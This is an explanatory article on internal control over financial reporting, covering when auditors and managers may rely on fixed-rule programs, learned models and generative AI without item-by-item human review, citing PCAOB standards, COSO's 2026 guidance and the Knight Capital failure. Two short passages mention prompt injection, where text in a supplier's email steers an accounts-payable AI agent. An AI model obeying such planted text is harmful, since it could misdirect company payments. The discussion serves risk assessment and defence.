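# When companies and auditors can rely on automated decisions without human review

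## What a control is and what it means to rely on one

An internal control is a manual or automated step meant to prevent error or fraud, or to detect it in time. The controls that protect a company's accounts are together called internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States, sets the standard for auditing ICFR, *AS 2201*. The standard describes ICFR as a process that gives "reasonable assurance" that the financial statements are reliable, and that process includes procedures meant to ensure that money leaves the company only as management and directors have authorised. Reasonable assurance falls short of certainty because people make mistakes, two employees can collude, and a senior manager can override a control that everyone else must follow.

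People used to carry out nearly all of these steps. Software now matches invoices, posts entries, flags suspicious payments and, in some companies, releases the money. Managers, directors and auditors therefore have to decide which of its outputs they can rely on without anyone reviewing each one. The terms used in that decision are older than the software, and one ordinary payment illustrates most of them.

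### Paying an invoice

A buyer in a manufacturer's purchasing department orders 200 pump seals at $40 each, for a total of $8,000. When the boxes arrive, a warehouse clerk counts 180 seals and enters that number in a receiving record. A week later, the manufacturer receives the supplier's invoice for all 200.

Authorisation is the decision, by someone entitled to make it, that a transaction may go ahead. It happens twice here, once before the company places the order and again before it pays. Who may authorise a transaction usually depends on the amount. KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025), a handbook for companies from one of the largest accounting firms, gives the example of a policy manual that limits how much each employee may approve and requires approval from someone more senior for larger sums, up to the chief executive if necessary.

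Verification is different from authorisation, though the two are easy to confuse when software does both. A clerk in accounts payable, the department that handles what the company owes its suppliers, compares the invoice with the order and the receiving record. Accountants call this a three-way match. It is useful because it checks the supplier's invoice against the buyer's order and the warehouse's count, which the supplier did not produce. Here the match fails because twenty seals are missing and the invoice is $800 too high. A manager who signed the invoice without the match would still have authorised the payment, but nobody would have verified it.

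After the supplier corrects the invoice, the clerk records a debt of $7,200 in the ledger, and the treasury department pays it. At the end of the month, someone in accounting reconciles the books by comparing the ledger's cash balance with the bank's statement and the recorded debts with the suppliers' statements. The reconciliation will show a payment that left the bank but was never recorded in the ledger.

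Even an order for a few boxes of seals is split among several people so that nobody can both make an error or commit a fraud and hide it. This is called segregation of duties. Suppose the buyer could also add suppliers to the company's files, confirm deliveries and release payments. He could invent a supplier, order from it, confirm that the goods came and pay himself, and all the documents would match. When the tasks are split, he needs an accomplice to do this. Small companies often have too few staff to divide the work this finely, and the PCAOB lets them meet the same objective with alternative controls, provided those controls work.

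The match happens before payment, so it is a preventive control. The bank reconciliation is a detective control because it finds problems after they have happened. Most companies need both. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which binds federal agencies but not companies, generally favors preventive controls. The reason is fairly obvious for payments, since a regular supplier will refund $800 paid by mistake but an invented supplier will not.

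### How a control fails

A control can fail in its design or in its operation. If the company accepts any invoice within 15 per cent of the value of the goods received, the match will pass the overcharge of about 11 per cent on the seals every time. The match is working as intended, so the deficiency is in its design. If the limit is a sensible 2 per cent but the clerk is busy at month end and ticks the box without opening the receiving record, the control has failed in operation even though its design is sound. The PCAOB also counts it as a failure of operation when the person performing a control lacks the authority or competence to do it well, although these terms apply more naturally to people than to programs.

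Auditors can find out whether a control works by asking the people involved, watching them, inspecting the documents or performing the control again themselves. The PCAOB ranks these methods in that order, from weakest to strongest, and does not accept asking alone. It allows a control to count as effective despite an occasional deviation.

The serious category is the material weakness, a deficiency or combination of deficiencies that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. A misstatement is material, roughly, if it is large or important enough to matter to investors. If someone switched off the match for every supplier for three months, and by luck every invoice in those months was right, the accounts would be correct, but the company might still have a material weakness because a material misstatement could have gone through. A company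 with even one material weakness cannot call its ICFR effective, and an auditor who reports on its ICFR must ordinarily give an adverse opinion.

When a program performs the match, its reliability depends on another layer of controls, the IT general controls, which govern who can access and change programs and how the company runs its computers. Guidance from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, AUASB (2021), gives typical examples: a set process for designing, testing and releasing program changes, a separation between those who make a change and those who move it into live use, and limits on who may schedule jobs that affect the accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 2110*, a companion standard on assessing risk, includes the risk that IT staff with more access than their work requires can undo the segregation of duties. For example, a programmer who can edit a supplier's bank details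 could divert payments without help from anyone in purchasing. When the general controls are sound, the PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person.

### Who does what

Management is responsible for a company's controls. The chief executive and chief financial officer design them or supervise their design, and the PCAOB requires the auditor to obtain a written statement in which management acknowledges this responsibility and confirms that it has assessed whether the controls work. KPMG tells companies that management remains responsible for effective internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) when AI or simpler automation does the work.

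Internal auditors test their own company's controls and report what they find. The external auditor, an independent firm, gives an opinion on the financial statements and, at many American listed companies, on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) as well. It may rely more on the internal auditors' work if they are competent and objective. However, it has to do more of the testing itself as the risk associated with a control increases.

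The external auditor's procedures are not part of the company's controls. If the auditor finds the $800 overpayment, the company's controls have still missed it. If the auditor finds a material misstatement that the controls would not have caught, the PCAOB treats the discovery as an indicator of a material weakness.

The audit committee, a committee of the board of directors, oversees financial reporting and the company's internal control over it (ICFR). It questions the people responsible for controls such as invoice matching but does not perform those controls. Ineffective oversight by the committee is an indicator of a material weakness in ICFR.

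### Three kinds of automation

Software can take over almost any step in paying for the seals, and the kinds of software differ a good deal in how predictable they are. Predictability is a more useful dividing line than the label "AI", because sources disagree about what the label covers. KPMG lists rule-based expert systems as a branch of AI, while *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) places rule-based automation outside it. That paper comes from the other main source of guidance here, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). COSO is a private body that five accounting and auditing associations sponsor, and most companies use its 2013 framework to design and judge their controls.

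The most predictable automated controls follow fixed rules. For example, a program might apply a rule that someone has written to compare the order, receiving record and invoice, and block payment if they differ by more than 2 per cent. If the invoice lists 200 seals and the receiving record shows 180, the program will block the payment every time it runs until someone changes the program, its settings or the data. Accountants call a control that a program carries out entirely an automated application control. Software "robots" that copy figures from one screen to another also follow fixed rules. A mistake in a rule affects every invoice the rule covers, but it is comparatively easy to find because it produces the same wrong answer each time. This consistency also makes benchmarking possible, which is the practice of carrying forward an earlier test of an automated control after verifying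 that the control has not changed.

Nobody writes down the rule that a learned model follows. Developers might give it several years of past invoices, marked to show which ones turned out to be duplicates or frauds, and the training process adjusts the model until its scores separate good invoices from bad ones reasonably well. KPMG's *AI in financial reporting processes* (2023) contrasts automation, which executes programmed commands, with AI, which learns from patterns in data without anyone prescribing how it should reach the result. For the seals invoice, the model might return a risk score of 0.83, and the company might hold every invoice that scores above 0.7. If nobody retrains or adjusts the model, it will typically give the same invoice the same score twice, but nobody can look up in advance the score for an invoice unlike any in the training data.

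Its performance can also drift, meaning that it changes over time as the data, the settings or the model itself change. In one of COSO's worked cases, an accounting team let a system record accruals, which are entries for costs the company has incurred but not yet paid, based on past invoice patterns. When a supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing, the system did not pick up the change and left out a necessary accrual. The team caught the omission through a detective control, its month-end comparison of actual with expected figures, but the close took longer and an adjustment was needed the following month. COSO describes the system as generative, but any model that extrapolates from old invoices could fail in the same way.

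Generative models, which produce new text, images or code, are harder to predict. COSO calls their outputs probabilistic and warns that they can be "confidently wrong". The same model can also give different answers when it reads the same document twice. Suppose the company uses one to read scanned delivery notes, and it misreads a smudged 180 as 200. The fixed-rule match that runs later works correctly, but it passes the invoice because the misread figure agrees with the 200 on the other two documents.

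An AI agent is a system built on such a model that carries out multi-step tasks and can act on other systems. It might notice the missing seals, write to the supplier, accept a credit note, amend the ledger entry and schedule the payment. In KPMG's examples of handling exceptions, the items that fail a check, older rule-based software can send them to the right person, while an AI tool can resolve them without human involvement. The company has not set the agent's sequence of steps in advance. Because the agent acts on what it reads, a supplier's email can contain text written to steer it, an attack called prompt injection.

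A single payment may well pass through all three kinds. A generative model reads the invoice, a learned model scores it for fraud and a fixed rule does the matching, so there may be no single answer to whether "the system" is reliable.

### What counts as reliance

COSO's guidance, released on 23 February 2026, defines reliance on AI in internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) as management depending on an AI system's outputs as part of the evidence that a control is well designed or works. COSO calls this a working definition, adopted for consistency with practice that is still developing. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) advises companies to treat the guidance as a whole as building on the 2013 framework, not as a prescriptive rulebook. The same idea of reliance applies easily to fixed-rule software, which COSO left out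 of scope.

In the definition's example of reliance, an AI system matches journal entries (the individual postings in the ledger) to their supporting documents, and management reviews and approves the posting "using only the AI output". In its example of non-reliance, the system suggests matches, and the person responsible for the control repeats the matching for all the items or a sample, then documents the review and approval.

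Both examples have a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews or approves outputs before they take effect. In the seals case, the first would mean that the finance manager sees a screen showing 200 ordered, 200 received and 200 invoiced. She clicks "approve", and the log records her name and the time. But everything she knows about the delivery came from the screen, so if the model misread the delivery note, she approves the payment without catching the error. The warehouse's own record would have shown 180, but she didn't open it. She has authorised the payment without verifying anything, so by COSO's definition the company is relying on the AI as much as if she had not been involved.

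In the second example, the control owner checks only a sample. If the system proposes 1,000 matches and the owner repeats 50 of them, the other 950 go through unchecked. COSO still classes this as non-reliance, presumably because the evidence for the control is now the owner's own work. That makes sense as a rule about evidence, but it is a slightly odd description of the risk, because the company still depends on the software for those 950 invoices. When COSO classes a company as relying on the AI, it expects the full standard of ICFR evidence, including a record of the prompt, configuration and model version. Its expectations may be lower under non-reliance.

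Management relies on an output as evidence that its control works, whereas an auditor relies on the control itself in order to do less direct checking of balances and transactions in the financial statement audit. The PCAOB requires an auditor who does this to have evidence that the control operated effectively throughout the whole period of intended reliance. The auditor may instead choose not to rely on the control and trace a larger selection of paid invoices back to orders and receiving records. Some direct checking is required either way, and a clean result from it does not prove that the control works. A company can therefore rely on its matching software while its auditor does not. If the auditor must also give an opinion on ICFR, it has to test the controls that matter to that opinion, whether or not it plans to rely on them in the financial statement audit.

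Practitioners, standard-setters and researchers disagree about when management or an auditor may rely on software without a person checking each item. Most of their positions fall into four groups. The first is that people can keep trusting a program that has been tested and has not changed since. The second is that a learned or generative model's output is only a claim, which a person must corroborate before the company depends on it. The third is that measured error rates can replace item-by-item review, much as a factory checks samples of its output. The fourth is that human review is itself too weak for companies and auditors to rely on it as much as they do.

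## A tested program that has not changed can be trusted

Long before accounting departments used machine-learning models, auditors accepted computer output that nobody had reviewed. They did so because a program that does not change treats similar cases the same way, including those that arrive late on the last day of the month.

A clerk may stop one bad invoice and approve the next because he is distracted, so an auditor has to check many of his decisions from across the year to estimate how often he makes mistakes. A program that has not changed applies the same rule every time, so the auditor only has to establish what that rule does, and in principle one example of each condition is enough.

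### One test for each condition

If a company orders 180 seals at $40 each and all of them arrive, the goods are worth $7,200, and the 2 per cent limit allows the invoice to differ by up to $144. Six test invoices would cover most of what the match should do.

| Test invoice | Correct result |
|---|---|
| $7,200, with a valid order and receiving record | Pass |
| $7,344, exactly at the limit | Pass |
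| $7,345, just over the limit | Block |
| $7,200, with no receiving record | Block |
| $7,200, citing an order that does not exist | Block |
| $7,200, with the number of an invoice the company has already paid | Block |

The number of tests depends on how many conditions the program contains, so a company that pays 60,000 invoices a year needs no more tests than one that pays 600. The PCAOB sets no number in *AS 2201*, but accepts that a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows a single transaction from its origin into the financial records, can be sufficient evidence that a control operates, depending on the risk.

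The weakness of this argument is that the tester has to know what the conditions are. Somebody may have exempted a group of suppliers from the match years ago, and testing the six invoices would not reveal it. Conditions also combine, so ten on/off settings give 1,024 combinations, and hardly anyone tests them all. Testers usually deal with this by reading the program's settings or code and choosing tests accordingly, which is tedious but possible because a person wrote the rules down.

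### Why the general controls matter

Paragraph .47 of *AS 2201* lists ten factors that affect a control's risk, and therefore how much evidence the auditor needs. One is whether a person or a program performs the control. A program generally counts as lower risk only "if relevant information technology general controls are effective".

A test result applies to earlier months only if the program has not changed since then. Suppose an employee with too much access raises the match's limit from 2 to 20 per cent on 3 March, lets a friendly supplier overcharge, and puts the limit back on 28 June. An auditor who runs the six test invoices in July will get six correct results, but they show only how the match behaves in July. The auditor can tell whether it worked the same way in March only by checking the controls over access and changes, and the records those controls produce.

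The other factors in the paragraph still apply to a program. The auditor has to consider whether the volume or nature of transactions has changed. If the manufacturer starts buying engineering advice as well as parts, the program will have no receiving record to compare with the invoice for the advice. The auditor also has to consider complexity and judgement. Matching three numbers involves almost no judgement, but estimating future warranty claims involves a lot, even when a program does it.

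Auditors often test controls before the year ends and then have to decide what more evidence they need for the remaining months. The PCAOB normally doesn't let them rely on inquiry alone, but it says inquiry might be enough for this update when the risk is low. An automated match that has not changed and is supported by strong general controls is a good candidate for this exception.

### Carrying last year's test forward

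Benchmarking extends the same reasoning from one year to the next. The PCAOB reasons in paragraph .B28 that entirely automated application controls generally do not break down because of human failure, so paragraph .B29 lets an auditor who tested the match in 2025 skip the specific tests in 2026.

Auditors can use benchmarking only if the general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective, and they must keep testing those controls. Computer operations matter because if the overnight job that loads the warehouse's records fails, an unchanged match will compare today's invoices with yesterday's deliveries. The auditor must also verify that the match itself has not changed since the last test, which the PCAOB calls the baseline. Stronger controls over program changes can reduce the evidence needed for this. Much of the work that benchmarking saves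 on testing the match therefore goes into testing the controls around it.

Paragraph .B30 covers the files, tables, data and parameters that a program uses. The PCAOB's example is a program that calculates interest from a table of rates. The invoice match also depends on its percentage limit, any list of exempt suppliers, and the table that converts boxes of seals into individual seals. If someone raises the limit to 15 per cent, the match will pass the supplier's original $800 overcharge, and an auditor who checks only the program will miss the change because the code is still the same.

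Paragraph .B31 gives three factors for judging how well a program suits benchmarking. The auditor should be able to trace the control to a defined program, which is easy for a match that runs in one module of the accounting system but not for one split between a spreadsheet and a file transfer. The application should also have few changes from one period to the next. The third factor is a reliable report of compilation dates, which show when someone last turned the program's source code into the version that runs. If the match was last compiled before the baseline test, that is evidence that nobody has altered it since, provided the programmers cannot edit the report.

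According to paragraph .B32, purchased software can be especially suitable when the vendor does not let customers modify the source code. A manufacturer that runs a standard package can change the settings of its match but not the code.

The auditor eventually has to test the program again to establish a new baseline. Paragraph .B33 sets no fixed interval, so the auditor decides when to retest by weighing the strength of the IT controls, what is known about any changes to the program, the timing of related tests and the consequences of an error. For a match that covers nearly all of the company's purchases, the consequences of an error would favour retesting fairly often.

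The paragraph's remaining factor is a change in the data, which can make a control ineffective even when nobody has touched the program. The PCAOB describes a control designed on the assumption that a file will contain only positive amounts, which stops being effective once credits appear in the file. The invoice match could fail in the same way if it checks only whether a supplier's document exceeds the value of the goods received by more than 2 per cent. A credit note is a negative amount, so it will never exceed that limit. If the supplier grants a credit of $800 and someone types $80, the match accepts it, and the company's books overstate its debt to the supplier by $720.

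### Records that exist only as files

A match is reliable only if the records it compares are reliable, and most of those are now electronic. In June 2024 the PCAOB amended two more of its standards, *AS 1105* on audit evidence and *AS 2301* on responding to risk, to address auditors' use of software to analyse such records. It filed the amendments with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, which has to approve its standards. The amendments apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, and CalCPA, the professional body for accountants in California, describes them as fully effective for audits of calendar year 2026.

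The notice in the Federal Register (2024) explains that the existing standards covered how to evaluate a sample, but did not specify what auditors should do about anything they found when testing selected items or the whole population. Modern tools often produce such findings. An auditor's software might rematch all 60,000 of the manufacturer's invoices and find 900 differences. Under the amended *AS 2301*, as CalCPA summarises it, the auditor must investigate whether such items indicate misstatements or control deficiencies, individually or in aggregate. Even if the 900 differences add up to very little money, they may be evidence that the company's own match was not blocking what it should have blocked.

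An auditor who uses one procedure for more than one purpose must achieve each of them. Rematching every invoice is a decent test of whether the recorded debts are right. To count as a test of the company's own matching as well, it must provide evidence that the matching works, and finding no errors in the invoices is not enough to show that.

Other amendments require auditors to evaluate the reliability of external information that the company gives them electronically. For example, someone in accounts payable could edit a supplier's invoice before sending the file to the auditor. CalCPA adds that when auditors test the company's controls over electronic information, they must include any relevant IT general controls. The amendments also stress the level of detail, because monthly purchase totals can agree while individual invoices are wrong.

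This extends the old argument for relying on a program to cover the program's data, but not AI. According to the Federal Register notice, the amendments do not address specific matters relating to AI or how audit firms should vet their own tools.

### When another company runs the program

Many companies rent their accounts payable software from a vendor that runs it on its own computers. A customer cannot inspect the vendor's change records, and the vendor would not want every customer's auditor in its offices. Usually, an independent auditor examines the vendor's controls once and writes a service auditor's report, which the vendor gives to its customers. In the United States, these are mostly known as SOC 1 reports.

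A company remains responsible for software it rents. If the vendor's service is part of the company's information system, the PCAOB counts it as part of the company's own ICFR, and the auditor needs evidence that the vendor's relevant controls work. A report that only describes the controls and their design, which practitioners call a Type 1 report, does not provide that evidence. The report must also include the service auditor's tests, the results, and an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively during a stated period. Practitioners call this a Type 2 report.

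Even a clean Type 2 report may not be enough for the company that receives it. The auditor has to check which applications and controls it covers, since a report on the vendor's payroll service isn't useful evidence about invoice matching. The auditor should also ask about the service auditor's reputation, competence and independence. Some reports include a caveat that the vendor's controls work only if customers do certain things themselves, such as setting a sensible limit for the match or removing the access of staff who have left. If the manufacturer does neither, it can't rely on the clean opinion.

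The report's tests may also end before the company's year does. If they end on 30 September and the year ends on 31 December, nobody has tested the last three months. When the gap is significant, the auditor must ask management what has changed at the vendor and whether any errors have been found in its processing. The longer the gap and the more important the service, the more additional evidence the auditor needs. That can mean contacting the vendor, asking for a service auditor to do further work, or visiting the vendor to test its controls.

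If a company has no suitable service auditor's report, its staff can repeat selected matches or reconcile the vendor's output with the original documents, and the auditor can test those checks. Even when the auditor uses such a report, the opinion on ICFR may not refer to it, so the auditor cannot pass responsibility for the conclusion to anyone else.

Hosted software also weakens one of the arguments for benchmarking. As with a purchased package, the customer cannot rewrite the code, but the vendor can, and may do so every few weeks. The customer then depends on the vendor's change controls for the assurance it used to get from owning a copy that stayed the same.

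### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The system was for trading rather than accounting, but the case clearly shows the risk of trusting a program without controlling changes to it.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, traces the failure to 2003. Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, contained a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using the function that year but left it on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different place in the router's code, which disabled the stop, and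 did not retest Power Peg.

Seven years later, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no marker on each order. Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring anyone to.

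On the morning of 1 August, before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers processed the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market with nothing to stop it. Trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven working servers, and they started running Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, Knight's servers turned 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

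Knight lacked control over program changes. The SEC found that a written procedure for a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the losses, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. In the PCAOB's terms, Knight had no valid baseline for Power Peg after 2005 and no reliable evidence in 2012 of which program was running where. Because the program had changed, the case doesn't refute the argument for trusting a tested program that has not changed.

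A test can easily miss a server running a different program. If the orders spread evenly across the servers, an auditor who sent a single order through the router that morning would have had a seven in eight chance of getting the right answer. One test per condition is enough only if every machine runs the same program. Knight missed the danger in its own reviews for a different reason. When it first assessed its controls, in 2011, it mostly listed the ones it had and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

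The SEC also criticised Knight for having no adequate check on the router's output, such as a comparison of the orders leaving it with the orders that had entered it. Such a comparison, similar to a three-way match, could have caught the error whatever the cause. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings.

### Freezing a learned model

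A learned model can also be kept unchanged. The manufacturer could store its trained fraud model as a file, fix the threshold at 0.7 and forbid retraining. One could then argue that the frozen model is just a long program that no person wrote, and that it should qualify for benchmarking like any other program. The argument has some force. A frozen model does not get tired or distracted, so the PCAOB's premise about human failure applies to it as much as to the invoice match.

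Several of the conditions also apply to models. The company can restrict who may replace the model or change the threshold, keep a record of every change, and have the auditor test those controls. It can also compute a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one character. The fingerprint is probably better evidence that nothing has changed than a report of compilation dates.

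The condition on tables and data is harder to meet. A fraud model may well use a supplier's recent history, such as its average invoice over the past 90 days. That average changes every day, so the same invoice could score 0.65 in June and 0.74 in September even though nobody has changed the model. The company can control how it calculates the average, but freezing it would remove information the model uses to detect fraud.

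The main difficulty is establishing a baseline, because benchmarking only carries an earlier test forward, and that test must have shown that the control worked. Six invoices could show this for the match because it has a short list of conditions. The model has no such list, so it may treat similar invoices differently. It might score a $7,200 invoice 0.69 and let it through, but score a $7,212 invoice 0.71 and stop it, even though any accountant would regard them as the same case. The model treats identical inputs alike, but this doesn't ensure that it treats similar ones alike, so testing one invoice shows only how it handles that invoice. The company can instead measure how often the model errs over many invoices, but that error rate also depends on which invoices arrive, so it can change even if the model does not.

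An auditor also can't easily decide when to retest a learned model. Someone can read the match's rule, notice that it assumes positive amounts, and ask whether the company has started to receive credit notes, but nobody has written down what a learned model assumes. The accrual system in COSO's example worked until a supplier changed its billing cycle, and an auditor would have had to guess beforehand that billing cycles mattered.

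Generative models meet fewer of the conditions, since even a frozen version can give different answers to the same input. Setting the model to always choose the most probable output reduces this variation, but small differences in how the servers do the arithmetic can still change a result. The prompt also acts as a parameter, and small changes to it can change the output. If someone shortens "read the quantity received" to "read the quantity", the model may start reporting the 200 seals on the order line instead of the 180 that arrived. A company can put the prompt under change control but not the text a supplier sends, and a prompt injection in that text can alter what the system does even when the company has changed nothing.

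Most companies use generative models that a vendor hosts. They may be able to request a particular version, but they usually cannot fingerprint the model file to confirm that it has not changed, and the vendor can withdraw the version at any time. A service auditor's report could give evidence about the vendor's change controls, but it probably would not show how accurately the model reads a particular manufacturer's delivery notes.

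### What the PCAOB has begun on AI

*AS 2201* dates from 2007, and its paragraphs on benchmarking do not mention learned models. The PCAOB spent much of 2026 asking what it should do about AI in general. On 31 March, it requested comments on its strategic priorities. George Botic, acting chair until February, specifically invited views on updating audit standards as companies and auditors use more AI, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026).

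The interim agenda that followed in May dropped nearly all of the previous leadership's projects but kept research on technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). The people who answered the request wanted clear guidance on the practical use of technology and AI as well as research. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback* lists technology and AI among the five general themes of the 71 comment letters the PCAOB received. In June the PCAOB (2026) asked for comments on its standard-setting and research agendas for the first time, and it updated them on 1 October, according to Hagy's *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (2026).

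In November, the PCAOB's public agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, contained no project to write a standard on AI. The research on data and technology continues, and a project on fraud may take account of new technology. The staff also plans guidance for auditors on the use of "super intelligence" by companies in financial reporting and by auditors themselves. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's current term for artificial intelligence, according to Proskauer's *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination?* (2026). The agenda gives no date for the guidance.

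Enforcement may move faster than guidance. On 10 November the PCAOB announced five specialised enforcement units, including a Super Intelligence Unit (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). CalCPA writes that PCAOB inspectors have already faulted firms for using AI to pick out unusual journal entries without documenting how they calibrated the tool, what data it used or how they dealt with false alarms. It cites no inspection report, so the claim is hard to check. It also mentions a PCAOB board member's worry that inspectors will demand so much documentation that AI will cost more to defend than manual sampling.

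The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board is somewhat further along. It proposed revisions to its audit evidence standards in August and published the first part of a guide to AI-enabled audit tools in November, though Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) notes that the guide adds no requirements. In the United States, an auditor who wants to benchmark a frozen model still has to justify doing so with paragraphs that the PCAOB wrote for programs whose rules a person can read.

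## A person must corroborate what a model produces

A test can establish how the invoice match will handle the next invoice, but not how a generative model will read the next delivery note. People who favour human review therefore want companies to treat the model's output as a claim, like a supplier's statement that it shipped 200 seals, and to have someone check it against independent evidence before relying on it.

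A clerk who cannot tell whether the number on the smudged delivery note is 180 or 200 will probably hesitate, and may telephone the warehouse. The model may return 200 with nothing to distinguish it from the numbers it read correctly. Its mistakes also tend to be plausible, because a generative model fills gaps with what usually appears in similar text, and delivery notes usually show the quantity that the buyer ordered. If the buyer ordered 200 and received 180, the model's most likely misreading may well be 200, which would hide the short delivery.

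A person who opens the warehouse's own record might also notice a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a delivery to a depot that closed in the spring, and the company can ask her afterwards why she approved the payment. A program could fetch the warehouse's figure too, so this argument is partly for independent evidence rather than for human review. The case for a person is strongest when the evidence is scattered or when nobody knows in advance what might be wrong.

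### COSO's guidance of February 2026

COSO's paper on generative AI is probably the fullest statement of this view for company accounts. It was written by three academics, a managing director at the accounting firm EY and a finance director at Meta. The paper keeps the five components of COSO's 2013 framework (control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring) and its 17 principles, and applies them to eight things a generative system can do, from reading documents to running a whole workflow. Sorting systems by what they do makes sense because product names change every few months, while an error such as a misread invoice causes the same trouble in any product.

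The paper bases its advice on five "foundational characteristics" of generative AI. The most important here is that outputs are probabilistic, so COSO concludes that controls should treat them as "claims requiring validation". The technology is also dynamic. Prompts, models and the data they draw on keep changing, so a company cannot assess the risk only once. It scales easily, and a small misreading can spread through thousands of entries before anyone checks them. Because almost anyone can start using it, a company has to control who builds and runs these systems. Finally, generative AI can help to govern generative AI, for example when a company compares the answers of several models.

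COSO calls for human corroboration in proportion to the risk, and tells companies to consider how much damage an error could do, how fast the damage could spread and how hard the error would be to detect. A model that drafts reminders to suppliers needs little review, but one that reads new bank details from a supplier's letter needs a great deal, because one wrong account number can send every later payment to a thief, and the company may not notice until the real supplier complains.

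In one of the paper's cases, a legal team used a generative system to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The system was accurate on clean PDFs but much worse on scanned faxes, so the team began sorting documents by type and sending the doubtful faxes to people. Reviewers also had to confirm each extracted clause before anyone based a legal decision on it. Accuracy later fell after the vendor updated its text recognition, but the team noticed the drop in its quarterly monitoring and went back to the old version within 24 hours. COSO does not name the company, so the case illustrates the method but isn't evidence that it works.

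COSO also asks companies to decide whether they need generative AI at all, since fixed-rule automation or older kinds of machine learning are more reliable for some tasks. Comparing three numbers is one such task. A manufacturer could sensibly use a generative model to read the delivery notes and an ordinary program to compare the numbers.

COSO's paper is not legally binding, and COSO acknowledges in a disclaimer that regulators may take a different view. If a company departs from the paper, its auditor may well ask what it does instead. Deloitte advises management to agree early with its internal and external auditors on what evidence will be sufficient for controls that use generative AI.

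### Helping with a decision and making it

For matters of significant impact, COSO suggests separating AI assistance from authoritative decisions. The system may propose a match or draft a ledger entry, but a person with the authority to decide must accept it. A company can enforce this in its software by allowing the system to create draft entries but not post them.

The separation protects authorisation, but it does not guarantee verification, because the person may accept the draft without opening any other record.

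COSO doesn't require a person to review every entry, either. In one of its examples, an AI agent reconciles accounts and posts entries by itself when its confidence in a match exceeds a validated threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a queue for human review, with enough context for the reviewer to understand the problem. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and the company samples the entries posted after the change. People still decide how confident the agent must be, but they no longer look at most of the entries. The phrase about claims requiring validation therefore need not mean that a person validates each claim.

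Finance departments seem to be more cautious than that in practice. According to KPMG's *AI Assurance, Risk, and Governance*, a 2026 paper on the concerns of chief accounting officers and corporate controllers, most finance leaders regard AI as manageable when it supports a human decision, but as a challenge for today's audit frameworks when it carries out a control independently. They put a human in the loop for almost all uses of AI and largely keep it out of journal entries and the core work of preparing financial statements.

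KPMG gives no sample size for these findings and does not explain how it gathered them, beyond saying that it works closely with large organisations. "Most finance leaders" could therefore refer to most of a very small group. The paper's only poll, on the pressure to adopt AI, also lacks a sample size. Still, its result is suggestive, because no respondent described their organisation as deliberately waiting to see. If that is typical, finance leaders are insisting on human review while their executives push them to adopt AI quickly.

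### What makes a review a control

In a review control, a person examines information and follows up on what looks wrong. Auditors had trouble with such controls long before generative AI. In 2010, the PCAOB inspected 309 combined audits of financial statements and ICFR and found that in 46 the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its ICFR opinion. One common fault was weak testing of management's reviews. The PCAOB's staff responded in October 2013 with *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11*, which explains how the existing standard applies to these controls without adding new rules.

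The staff said that a sign-off on a review provides little or no evidence by itself that the review was effective. The auditor needs to understand what the reviewer expected to see, how she spots significant differences from it, and how she investigates and resolves them. The staff had in mind reviews such as a manager's comparison of monthly results with the budget, but the advice applies equally to the finance manager who approves AI-matched invoices.

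The person checking the output must be competent. For the seals, she must know that the warehouse counts single pieces while some suppliers count boxes, so "20" on a delivery note may be correct. She must also know what errors the model tends to make. COSO expects people who perform these controls to understand the risks of generative AI well enough to identify and correct errors, and it accepts that some will need retraining. In another of its examples, a system that assigns audit papers to reviewers by expertise sent some work on controls to a junior employee because of a wrong tag. The log would have recorded a review even though the reviewer was not qualified.

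Even a competent reviewer can do little without the source evidence. The manager needs the warehouse's record and the original scan, preferably one click away from the figures the model extracted. Alert No. 11 stresses that a review depends on the accuracy and completeness of the reports the reviewer uses. A summary written by the model that did the matching gives her no independent evidence of accuracy or completeness.

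Review time is easier to measure than competence, and auditors could probably use it more. Suppose the log shows that the manager approved 400 invoices in a four-hour afternoon. That leaves 36 seconds for each, enough to read a summary but hardly enough to open three documents and compare them. A company that assigns 400 reviews to one afternoon is limiting how thorough they can be. The alert doesn't set a minimum review time, and a sensible minimum would depend on the invoice.

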